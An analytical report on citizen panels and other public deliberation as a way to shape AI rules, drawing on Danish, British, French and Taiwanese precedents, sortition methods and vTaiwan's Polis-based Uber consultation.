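# Citizen panels and public deliberation on AI rules, and what the Taiwanese precedents show

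## What a citizen panel is and what it is meant to do for AI rules

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, picked largely by lot, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give the authorities their considered view. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public, because its members are meant to resemble the wider population. The idea goes back to classical Athens, and its modern revival began in the 1980s. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has counted 733 such panels between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes and designs them. In the past few years, governments, AI companies and campaigners have applied the method to AI. They often point to Taiwan, which held a citizens' assembly on AI and information integrity in 2024. Supporters generally promise that the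 public will accept a rule more readily if a panel helped make it, and that the panel will change what the rule says.

AI rules, often called guardrails, limit what AI systems may do or how people may build and use them. Legislators set some of these rules, for instance by banning a use, and regulators fill in the detail and enforce them. Developers set many more themselves, in the documents that specify how a model should behave and in the safety tests it must pass before release. A citizen panel can advise legislators, regulators or developers.

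Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that the case for asking the public is strongest when a decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out and the stakes justify the cost of asking. Their examples include a regulator's limits on relationships between people and AI systems, and a developer's choice of the safety threshold for releasing a more capable model. They want panels inside companies as well as governments because, they argue, companies know more about their systems and can act faster than a legislature. Several of them run deliberative exercises for a living and two worked at Meta, so the argument comes from inside the field.

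### From the question to the reply

Suppose a ministry wants advice on chatbots that act as companions. It starts by setting a question. "What limits, if any, should apply to AI companions for under-16s?" leaves the panel free to answer "none", whereas "How can we protect children from AI companions?" assumes that they need protection. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, which follows good-practice principles from the OECD, recommends a neutral question in plain language, tied to a defined public problem.

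The organisers then invite people at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them. The letter should come from somebody senior, and the organisers should offer pay, expenses and help with childcare. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that, according to practitioners, 2 to 5% of those invited usually accept. Young people, rural residents, poorer people and ethnic minorities tend to accept less often. A second lottery among the volunteers fills the seats, with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. Local panels typically have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185.

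Members are not expected to know the subject beforehand. A group of academics, independent experts and interested parties compiles a briefing of 50 to 200 pages and arranges speakers from different sides, each with the same amount of time. Members question the speakers and can call others of their own, which gives them only partial protection against a slanted line-up. The political science blog article *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, published by The Loop, criticises organisers for not reporting how they find and select experts, although a panel may hear from fewer than ten or more than a hundred. A balanced line-up is harder to achieve for AI than for many subjects, since many of the experts work for the companies whose products the panel is discussing.

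Much of the discussion happens in small private groups, which report back to the full panel. A trained facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. The organisation running the panel should be separate from the ministry that pays for it. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days, and many national assemblies have taken 15 to 25 days.

Members then draft recommendations, revise them several times and vote on each one. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for including a recommendation at 75 to 80% support and gives members the final say on wording. Most proposals seem to get well over that threshold. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which argues for panels to decide on the use of personal data, cites a study in which three quarters of proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. Such high agreement could come from good discussion or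 from proposals so vague that hardly anyone would object, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

In the last step, the authority responds to the panel's recommendations. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* calls for a formal public response that lists which recommendations the authority will carry out and which it will not, with reasons, followed by a progress report after three months and another every six months. Many authorities may fall short of this standard.

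### Who ends up in the room

A panel's claim to resemble the public depends on the second lottery, which chooses members from the volunteers. In a hypothetical country where 40% of adults are graduates, the organisers write to 25,000 people, and 1,000 volunteer for 100 seats. Of these volunteers, 600 are graduates. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a one-in-ten chance and seat about 60 graduates, 20 more than their share of the population. Stratified selection instead reserves 40 seats for graduates and 60 for everyone else, so a graduate's chance of selection is 40/600, or about 6.7%, and a non-graduate's is 60/400, or 15%.

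The second draw was unfair to graduates who volunteered, but over the whole process, graduates and non-graduates who were sent letters had about the same chance of selection. About 10,000 letters went to graduates, 6% of whom volunteered, and 15,000 to non-graduates, 2.7% of whom volunteered. Multiplying each group's rate of volunteering by its chance in the second draw gives 0.4% for both. Flanigan, Gupta and their co-authors built a selection method on the same idea. They estimate how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, and give those less likely to volunteer a higher chance of selection to compensate.

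Real panels apply quotas for several traits at once, so the selection method affects each volunteer's chance of a seat. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested a method then in wide use on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. Their replacement keeps the chances as equal as the quotas allow, and the volunteer least likely to be chosen still had between 26% and 65% of the chance that a plain lottery would have given.

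In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose a selection rule that is easier to explain to a suspicious public. Organizers draw a full panel at random, check it against the quotas, and if it fails, discard it and draw a new one. Doing this literally would take far too long, so they wrote an algorithm that reaches the same result faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

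No method of this kind can correct for differences in people's willingness to volunteer. The 60 non-graduates on the panel come from the 400 who said yes, and they may not think like the 14,600 who did not. If one non-graduate in five followed AI news closely, and these people volunteered at four times the rate of the rest, they would make up half of the non-graduate volunteers and take about half of the non-graduate seats, even though the panel met its education quota exactly.

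Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, but only if they identify the right attitude and enough people who hold it volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110 people in 2020, about 60,000 people received an invitation and 1,715 volunteered. People who were "not at all concerned" about climate change were due 6.5 seats in proportion to their numbers, but only four of them had volunteered. A panel on AI could easily have too few volunteers who never use the technology or who distrust whoever is inviting them.

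Quotas have smaller weaknesses too. A panel can meet its quotas for women and for young people and still have the wrong number of young women. Volunteers can also lie on the form. In the example above, a graduate who hides their degree more than doubles their chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) looks for selection methods that limit the gain from lying.

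### Other ways of asking the public

People often use the names for these exercises loosely, and a good deal turns on which one an authority has actually held.

| Format | Who takes part | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members drawn by lot and matched to the population, over several days | Recommendations that the members write and vote on |
| Deliberative Poll | A random sample, often of a few hundred people, usually over a weekend | The change in their answers to a fixed questionnaire |
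| Stakeholder panel | Representatives of different sectors, such as companies, unions and campaign groups | Advice or a compromise between organised interests |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Comments, which officials read and summarise |
| Opinion poll | A representative sample, answering alone and without briefing | Percentages that record first reactions |

Only the assembly and the Deliberative Poll are mini-publics. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that organisers survey a random sample, bring its members together to read balanced briefings and question experts, and then ask them the original questions again. In a South Korean poll in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and support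 for South Korea having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Participants never have to agree on a text, so they face less pressure to conform. But the authority gets percentages on questions the participants didn't write, and no proposals from them.

A stakeholder panel is based on a different theory of representation. Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013), in *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*, give several good reasons for using one. Organised groups know the policy history, can do their own research and may be able to block a decision they had no part in. People who don't follow the process may also be reassured that a group they trust took part.

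The trouble is deciding whom to invite. Governments tend to invite groups they already know and find reasonable. In Alberta, Canada, officials regularly include the Pembina Institute in talks on the environment, so some other environmental groups see it as compromised. Levine, in *citizens, stakeholders, publics, interest groups?*, adds that defining people by their stake ties each of them to a fixed priority, so they will negotiate but have little reason to change their minds.

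Anyone can respond to an open consultation, so most responses come from people with the time and a motive to do so. The same is true of Polis, the software that sorts opinions in Taiwan's vTaiwan process, when anyone may join. Open participation also doesn't ensure that policymakers listen. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that they pay little real attention to what citizens tell them about AI.

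### The benefits claimed, and the evidence each would need

The OECD (2022) says in its guidelines on citizen participation that involving citizens can make decisions more legitimate and improve their outcomes. Ovadya and his colleagues make similar claims for AI. These claims involve three benefits: better judgement, buy-in, and influence on the decision. A panel could deliver any one of them without the others.

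Better judgement is the hardest to measure. The South Korean figures show that people changed their minds, but not that they judged better. A convincing study would need a test of what the members had learned and a comparable group that had no briefing or discussion, in case opinion was changing anyway. It would also help to run a second panel on the same question, with different people preparing the briefing, and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

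Buy-in concerns people who were not on the panel. A hundred satisfied members are weak evidence about millions of others, most of whom may never have heard of the exercise. The natural test is to survey outsiders, tell half of them that a citizen panel backed a rule and the other half that officials wrote it, and compare how many accept it, especially among those who dislike the rule. Advocates more often quote support for panels in general, but people can like the idea of panels and still reject a particular rule that goes against them. DemocracyNext's guide, for example, reports a 2020 survey across France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in which an average of 77% thought it important for governments to create citizens' assemblies.

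A panel has influenced an authority if the authority would have acted differently without it. A law that matches a recommendation is some evidence of this, but officials may have planned the law already or adopted only the recommendations that suited them. Better evidence would be a draft from before the panel met, a changed draft from afterwards, and a record of why it changed.

### How much authority a panel has

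A panel's influence depends largely on what the authority promised at the outset. Ovadya and his co-authors use numbered levels, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars, to describe how much power the authority gives up. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 a panel advises, and the authority is free to ignore the advice. At level 2 the panel writes a rule that takes effect unless the authority rejects or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the panel makes binding decisions within its remit. At level 4 a set condition, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically triggers a binding process. At level 5 the authority also gives up control over when and how such processes happen.

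This scale has no separate level for a duty to reply. Kyi and colleagues note that in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, and that authorities may have to give reasons for the ones they reject. The recommendations are still advice, since the government can refuse them, but it has to refuse in public, which makes it more awkward to shelve a report quietly.

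The best-known exercises by AI companies rank low on the scale. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 project, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for an AI model, at level 1. The project could have reached level 2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the results. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they also only inform the company's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board does make binding rulings on individual posts, but it was not set up to represent the public.

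According to the paper, not every panel should have more power. If a panel's members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, an authority that has promised to obey them is committed to a bad decision. At level 1, officials can still give the result less weight if they notice, for example, that climate sceptics did not take part.

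## Citizen panels on technology and policy before AI, and what governments did with their advice

The closest forerunners of today's AI panels met in Denmark. The Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and give independent advice, as Heierbacher explains in *The Danish Board of Technology*. A year later the Board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Genetic technologies were at an early stage, as Marris and Joly point out, so politicians still had much to decide.

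A consensus conference is a mini-public of about 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject. They read up on it, decide what to ask, question experts at a hearing, and write a report. Participedia, an online catalogue of participation exercises, describes a Danish panel of 16 whose report listed the points they agreed on and went to politicians in government and parliament as advice. Panels this small can easily miss a minority view. If one Dane in ten held some opinion, a random group of 16 would include nobody who held it almost one time in five.

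After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. The panel may have influenced that decision, but Danish politicians were already wary. *Denmark* (Toft, 1996) describes a 1986 law, passed after a heated public debate, that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms. That law didn't deal with research money, so it doesn't fully explain the later decision. Still, given that wariness, parliament might well have withheld the money without hearing from a panel.

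Later conferences are no easier to judge. In September 1995 a lay panel met for four days in a Copenhagen theatre to consider gene therapy, including whether Denmark should allow it. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* credits the panel with contributing to the public debate and to parliament's coming decisions. This claim is modest and almost impossible to check. The panel also depended heavily on its experts. When the experts answered that nobody could patent a medical treatment, the panel had little means of checking whether they were right.

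Denmark held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. The government then dissolved the Board as a public body, and a private foundation took over its work. Česnulaitytė finds in *Key trends*, a chapter of an OECD report, that authorities elsewhere often used panels to assess technology between 1995 and 2005 but did so less afterwards.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

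Britain held its first consensus conference in 1994, also on genetic modification. The government held the much larger GM Nation? debate in summer 2003, while it was considering whether to allow commercial GM crops. The debate involved more than 600 public meetings and smaller groups, and anyone could fill in a questionnaire. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes its official aim of informing the government about the range of public views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

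The organisers knew that the open meetings would attract people who were already engaged, so they added ten "narrow but deep" groups, which met once at the start and once at the end. The Open University's teaching material describes these as a kind of control group, meant to show how far the people who came to the open meetings resembled everyone else. There were more than 36,000 questionnaires, but they too could be affected by self-selection bias. To check for this, *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compares the answers with those of a representative sample of the British public.

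A parliamentary committee called the exercise "an opportunity missed" in its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003), though it saw modest success in some areas. It found that the debate had mostly reached "a self-selecting group which already held views about GM", and it blamed the government for providing too little money and far too little time. The scientific review, the economic review and the results of the farm trials all came out too late to inform the discussion.

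The Danish panels were too small to measure public opinion, but their members had time to learn and ask questions. GM Nation? drew many more people, but a minister who disliked the result could reasonably reply that the participants had made up their minds beforehand, and a larger turnout would not have solved this problem.

### Taiwan's panels before its digital tools

Taiwan's officials and academics were experimenting with public deliberation long before the software and online consultation that earned it most of its reputation in the field. Taipei Times (2021), reviewing a book by the scholar Mei-Fang Fan, traces the practice to consensus conferences on national health insurance in 2002, twelve years before vTaiwan began.

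Taiwanese organisers adapted the foreign models from early on. Deng and Wu (2010) describe a "civic groups forum" on reforming health insurance premiums, which they designed and tested in 2003. It combined elements of the consensus conference and the Deliberative Poll, with readable briefings, expert lectures and testimony, and group discussion. The participants were civic groups, which made its composition closer to that of a stakeholder panel than a mini-public. The designers chose civic groups because they wanted a method that suited a newly democratic country.

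Surrogate motherhood, contentious in Taiwan since the 1980s, was the best test of what such advice could achieve. In 2004 the Department of Health announced a citizen panel that would follow what it called a Western model. According to Taipei Times (2004), childless couples, doctors, lawyers and feminists held sharply opposed views, and few people expected agreement. One critic, Josephine Ho, called the procedures questionable. The panel nevertheless endorsed surrogacy under certain conditions.

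Eight years later, agreement among the first panel's members had still not settled the policy on surrogacy. Taipei Times (2012) reports that the government's health promotion bureau considered surrogacy controversial and wanted further citizens' meetings to clarify the disputed points. Twenty members of the public were preparing for a second consensus conference, with the same university department involved. This could mean that officials valued the method, or that they found panels a convenient way to avoid a decision.

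### How often authorities take the advice

Several researchers have tried to count how often authorities carry out panels' recommendations, since single cases are easy to pick to suit an argument. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) has the best-known figures and covers 289 panels held between 1986 and October 2019. In 36% of the cases with data, the authority carried out every recommendation. In another 40% it carried out more than half, and in 11% it carried out none.

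The OECD had data on implementation for only 55 of the 289 panels. In about 42 of those 55, or 76%, the authority carried out most of the advice. Depending on what happened with the panels without data, the rate for all 289 could be anywhere from about 15% to about 96%, though neither extreme is likely. The 76% is probably too high, because an authority that shelves a report has little reason to publicise the fact, and the OECD got much of its information from organisations that run and promote panels.

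The database is also incomplete. Česnulaitytė counts 19 consensus conferences across all OECD countries, fewer than Participedia lists for Denmark alone. Coverage has grown since, and the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* shows a peak of 62 panels in 2021, but the number of panels doesn't show what happened to their advice.

The OECD's percentages are also limited because they count panels rather than proposals. A council could repaint nine crossings, drop the one expensive recommendation, and still have carried out 90% of the advice. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by tracking individual proposals. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each of 39 local exercises held in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011, then used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to them by 2014. If officials accepted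 a proposal but did nothing, the researchers recorded it as rejected.

Local authorities fully carried out 36% of the proposals, carried out about 32% in part or in altered form, and rejected the remaining 32%. The middle group is very mixed, and includes programmes that a council started and then abandoned, and facilities built in a quite different part of town.

Font and colleagues then estimated which proposals did best:

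| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full adoption with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both local politicians and officials | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 31% |
| No challenge to existing practice | 42% | 26% |

Councils tended to cherry-pick proposals that were cheap and that they already liked. The link with internal support may be somewhat exaggerated, because some of the evidence comes from interviews held years later, and officials may wrongly remember having always favoured the schemes that went ahead. Faulty memory is less likely to have affected the cost and funding results.

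The design of the exercise also mattered. Proposals from exercises with facilitators, outside consultants and good information had a 45% chance of full adoption, compared with 24% for those from exercises with none of these. The figure was 51% for participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend money the council has set aside. This higher rate makes sense because the council had already committed the money.

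The Spanish findings do not apply directly to a national panel on AI, because most of the exercises were participatory budgets, strategic plans and standing advisory councils, and many proposals were small. Font and colleagues expect lower adoption where more of the proposals challenge existing policy.

### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is a better guide to what happens when the proposals are difficult. President Emmanuel Macron called it after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over government policies that protesters saw as unfair. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020. According to CESE, the advisory council that ran the convention, they were asked to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Legal experts helped draft their 149 proposals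 so that they could go straight into legislation.

Macron had promised in January 2020 to submit the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct regulation, according to Cdurable.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). That June he rejected three and accepted the other 146, though it was unclear exactly what he had accepted. In the record of a parliamentary question, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, an opposition deputy described him as ready to open a "discussion" of the 146, a much weaker commitment than sending them on unchanged. Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous and notes that there were filters in practice, arguably with good reason, since a president can't stop parliament from amending a text he sends it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention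 for Climate*, treats the episode as a warning about promises that a state cannot keep.

The dispute over the promise turned to which measures counted as implemented. The campaign network Réseau Action Climat, in its *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, listed 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented but that the campaigners could not find in the 2021 budget bill, where they thought the measures belonged. Other measures passed in reduced form. For example, members had asked the government to improve an allowance for people who cycle or share a car to work and, above all, to extend it to everyone. Parliament raised the maximum from €400 to €500 but did not extend the allowance, and fewer than 1% of employees were receiving it at the time, according to Réseau Action Climat (2020).

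Many members felt that Macron had broken his promise, Natura Sciences reported. They had wanted to make "ecocide", or severe environmental destruction, a crime. The government proposed a lesser offence instead, which members rated 2.7 out of 10.

The results look better several years on. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities had implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. If these shares apply to all 149 proposals, about 30 were implemented as written, 76 were implemented with changes and 43 were not implemented. Supporters can therefore cite the 71% implemented in some form, while critics can cite the 80% not implemented as written. The 51% figure is hard to interpret without assessing how much of each measure's original purpose remained.

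Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the French government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed recommendations. The preference for incentives matters for AI rules because most guardrails are restrictions, so a panel that recommends them is asking for the type of measure the government was less willing to adopt.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of adopted proposals would not measure a panel's influence, because the government may have already planned some of them. Suppose one city's panel makes 50 recommendations and the council adopts 40, but 36 of those were already in its budget. Another city's council adopts only 10 of its panel's 50, none of which it had planned. The first panel has the higher adoption rate, 80% against 20%, but it caused at most four of the adopted measures, while the second may have caused all ten.

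Font and colleagues suspect that many of the successful Spanish proposals would probably have gone ahead without any public request. A high adoption rate can even be a bad sign if members have learned to ask only for what officials will accept.

A panel's influence depends on what the authority would have done without it, which people often fail to consider. The OECD's report credits a 2014 citizens' jury in South Australia with helping to cut fatal and serious road injuries by 28% from their 2012 peak. But injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, and because the peak came two years before the jury met, some of the drop may have come before any of the jury's measures took effect. The same problem arises in crediting Taiwan's 2024 assembly with the country's law on scam advertisements.

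The evidence from France on this point is mixed. IDDRI, a French policy institute, wrote in 2020 that critics accused the convention of producing nothing new. It agreed that members had started from measures already under discussion, but thought they had contributed in other ways, partly by asking why nobody had carried out the most ambitious ones. Averchenkova and colleagues, however, found that a number of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate. If one of those later became law, the convention has a fairly good claim to credit for it. But a panel can also deserve credit for an old idea if it had been stalled for years and advanced only because the panel backed it.

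Counting adopted recommendations can also miss some of a panel's influence. A minister may drop an unpopular plan because a panel is about to discuss it, or a rejected proposal may return under the next government. Besides comparing drafts from before and after the panel, researchers can list what the authority had already planned and look at what similar authorities did without a panel. The list takes little work to make, and an authority could publish it on the day it sends out the invitations.

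## vTaiwan and the Uber consultation, 2014 to the present

vTaiwan is the consultation process behind much of Taiwan's reputation for digital democracy. Volunteer programmers and a government minister started it at the end of 2014, and its best-known case, in 2015, dealt with the ride-hailing company Uber. People often cite it alongside citizens' assemblies, but it is not a mini-public. Anyone could join the online part, and officials, companies and academics did most of the talking at the meetings, so vTaiwan was closer to an open consultation followed by a stakeholder panel. The organisers published transcripts and shared their voting data. This makes it possible to compare what people agreed in 2015 with what the government was already planning, and with what it did over the next four years.

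### From an occupied parliament to a consultation

In spring 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days to stop a trade agreement with China that the government was trying to rush through. The protests became known as the Sunflower Movement. *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016) describes strangers debating the agreement in the surrounding streets while volunteers broadcast their discussions to the rest of the country. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped with the live streams and later became Taiwan's digital minister, estimates the crowd at half a million and recalls that about 20 organisations had agreed on shared demands by the end.

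Some of the volunteers came from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists that formed in late 2012 out of frustration with government secrecy. Its members build their own versions of official websites, at addresses that replace the "o" in "gov" with a zero. According to Barry, the community had more public credibility after the occupation than the government, whose president had an approval rating barely above single digits.

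In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy rationally. In return, Barry reports, she offered "binding consultation". She also wanted speed, because people kept telling her that new internet rules would take three to five years. Volunteers built the platform in a few weeks and set the rules of discussion, while Tsai made sure that ministries answered questions within seven days.

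The first topic was a law on closely held companies, which have few shareholders. The consultation opened on 1 February 2015, and parliament passed the law on 1 May. Participants made about 200 suggestions online, and about 20 people contributed in person. The organisers used an ordinary web forum, which took three full-time volunteers to moderate and usually reached only tens of people.

For Uber, Tang said, the existing process didn't work. Its legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing, so that neither the media nor parliament could dismiss the result. The organisers replaced the forum with Polis, which could handle far more people, and the process settled into four stages:

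- Proposal. Government bodies or volunteers suggest a topic, and the organisers explain it to the public. Most of the people affected need to be online, so many subjects don't qualify.
- Opinion gathering. The organisers open a Polis survey, and spread it through Facebook advertisements and the networks of the groups involved.
- Broadcast meetings. Officials, companies, academics and volunteers respond to the survey results in front of an online audience.
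- Drafting. The government turns the agreed points into rules, or explains point by point why it can't.

The volunteers deliberately left the last stage to ministries and parliament. Tang said in *Interview with Dane Gambrell and Beth* (SayIt, 2020) that they didn't want to compete with elected representatives for legitimacy. Tang thought the process worked best on new subjects, before ministers and legislators knew much about them.

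### How Polis finds agreement

Participants using the Polis software read short statements written by other people and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each one. Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can reply to one, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic. AI companies have since used Polis to ask the public how their models should behave.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), several of whom helped develop the method, explain it in *Polis*. The software keeps a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

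Each participant's row may contain a hundred numbers, too many to plot directly, so the software uses a standard technique called principal component analysis to draw a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second is the next most divisive combination that is independent of the first. People who voted alike appear close together.

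Anyone who voted only a few times has a row of mostly averages, which puts them near the middle of the map. To correct for this, the software divides the total number of statements by the number each person voted on, then multiplies that person's distance from the centre by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

Polis then divides the map into opinion groups using a method called k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries this with two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups. It does not test whether everyone belongs to a single group.

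Finally, Polis scores each statement for what its makers call group-aware, or group-informed, consensus. For each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = (agree votes in group 1 + 1) / (votes in group 1 + 2) × (agree votes in group 2 + 1) / (votes in group 2 + 2) × …

The extra 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates from a few votes. If nobody in a group has voted, its estimate is one half.

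Suppose there are two groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 2 | 81% | 96/102 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks Statement B far higher because 70% of each group supports it, while nearly all of the smaller group rejects A. This ranking is useful to an official looking for a rule that neither side will fight.

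However, scores from different surveys are not comparable. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.64 when there are two groups and 0.33 when there are five. A statement that nobody in the small group had seen, but that had as much support as B in the large group, would score 0.35, well above A. Votes also don't measure how much people care about a statement, so "Regulation should be fair" could easily outscore any proposal that would settle an issue. Small and colleagues plan to let participants mark statements as important to them.

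The calculation also covers only the people who took part. If the 20 were the only members of their profession to hear about the survey, or 20 friends who had organised a campaign, the scores would be the same. More participants wouldn't solve this. Britain's debate on GM crops had the same problem despite 36,000 questionnaires.

### The Uber consultation in 2015

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013. It described itself as a technology company, while the transport ministry considered it an unlicensed taxi business. The 2015 dispute was about uberX, a service in which people carried passengers in their private cars. vTaiwan's organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers to a month-long Polis survey that July and August, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different regions.

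Reports of the turnout vary. *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's independent analysis of the voting data, gives 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. Small and colleagues put participation at close to 2,000, but only 1,238 people and 98 comments remained after moderation and the removal of people who cast fewer than seven votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000. Few participants may have been drivers. The moderator had entered the statements "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver" before voting opened, and both were among the less popular statements on Moats and Tseng's map of the first day.

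The participants fell into two groups, broadly for and against Uber. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the map's other axis, which roughly tracked attitudes to regulation, accounted for another 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation. Both groups still agreed that safety came first, that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. One of the most popular statements urged the government to use Uber's arrival to improve ordinary taxis.

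Tang has said that people moderated their statements to win votes from the other side. Tang's example in a 2016 blog post was the anti-Uber group. The group first supported a call for Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, then a week later softened this to a demand that the ministry act against unlicensed passenger vehicles. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts the post in machine translation.

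Moats and Tseng's list of comments casts doubt on this example. The moderator entered ten statements on 30 June, and one of them makes the milder demand in very similar words. The call to cancel Uber's registration came later, on 16 July. Both sources are translations, and a participant may have written another mild version afterwards. But if the moderator's statement is the one in the example, Uber's opponents agreed with something the organisers had supplied and did not write it themselves as a compromise.

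Moats and Tseng also criticise the survey's opening question, which asked whether uberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies and so invited a yes-or-no answer. The moderator deleted or reworded many comments, which required judging what people meant. The software found four groups on the first day but only two by the third, and shortly afterwards the comments became more plainly for or against Uber. Moats and Tseng can't tell whether displaying two groups caused this change or reflected a split that was already forming. In their own map of the votes, many people in each group supported statements popular with the other.

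On 27 August 2015 about 30 people met to discuss the results. According to the transcript in archive.tw's *UberX consultation* (2015), nearly 200 others watched online. Shareable gives a figure of 1,875, which may include people who watched the recording. The host presented six joint recommendations from the survey and admitted that some conflicted. The recommendations included fair regulation that did not protect vested interests, and a way of paying tax that would convince the Taiwanese public.

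The ministry's representative then argued that Uber set the fares, trained the drivers and sent them to passengers, so it was running a transport business. He added that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis and that taxi drivers were among the country's low earners. Uber answered that private cars stand idle 80% of the time, and that the legal requirements for rental fleets, NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars, made no sense for part-time drivers. The taxi company Taiwan Taxi said it could offer better service than Uber if the government let it vary its fares as Uber did.

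The most revealing exchange was about insurance. Uber's presentation promised NT$20 million of extra protection for passengers and third parties, and one participant asked which company insured it. Uber's representatives described a global policy that would pay out if a driver's own cover ran out. They could not name the insurer and had not brought the policy, though their legal adviser later promised to send it to the minister's office. The survey had shown that people wanted drivers to be insured, but the face-to-face questioning showed how little Uber could say about the cover it was advertising.

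No official promised a change in the rules that evening. Tsai closed the meeting by pressing Uber to publish its Taiwanese income and clarify who would be responsible in a dispute. The host said online discussion would continue for at least 30 days.

### What the government did next

The government later pledged to ratify four points, according to an August 2016 report by Barry. In October, the ministry published rules for a new category of "diversified" (multipurpose) taxi, as Taipei Times and Focus Taiwan reported at the time.

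| What the government pledged | What happened |
|---|---|
| Taxis no longer need to be yellow | Adopted for the new category, which passengers must book by phone or online |
| High-end app-based taxis may operate if they don't undercut existing meters | Adopted, with a minimum fare no lower than that of standard taxis |
| Apps must show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and customer ratings | Adopted in very similar terms |
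| Operators must report tax on each ride to the finance ministry | Uber's taxes were still in dispute in January 2017 |

This close match is much better evidence of influence than most consultations can offer. But the transcript of the 2015 meeting weakens it a little. The ministry's representative said the government was already discussing high-grade taxis, so it might have created the new category anyway. The minimum fare also has no obvious source in the survey. Small and colleagues don't mention it among the themes that both groups supported, and several participants had praised Uber for being cheap. The minimum fare may have come from later talks with the taxi trade.

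The rules also left out what Uber wanted most. The first point in Tang's summary of the agreement, in a transcript on SayIt, is that private cars "dispatched through a digital platform should be legal". The new rules allowed ordinary-looking cars to work as taxis, but only with a licence. *Government holds firm in talks with Uber* (Wu, Chen and Kuo, 2017) reported that in January 2017 the ministry still refused to allow services that matched private cars with passengers. Either Tang's wording was loose or the government did not carry out the agreement's main point.

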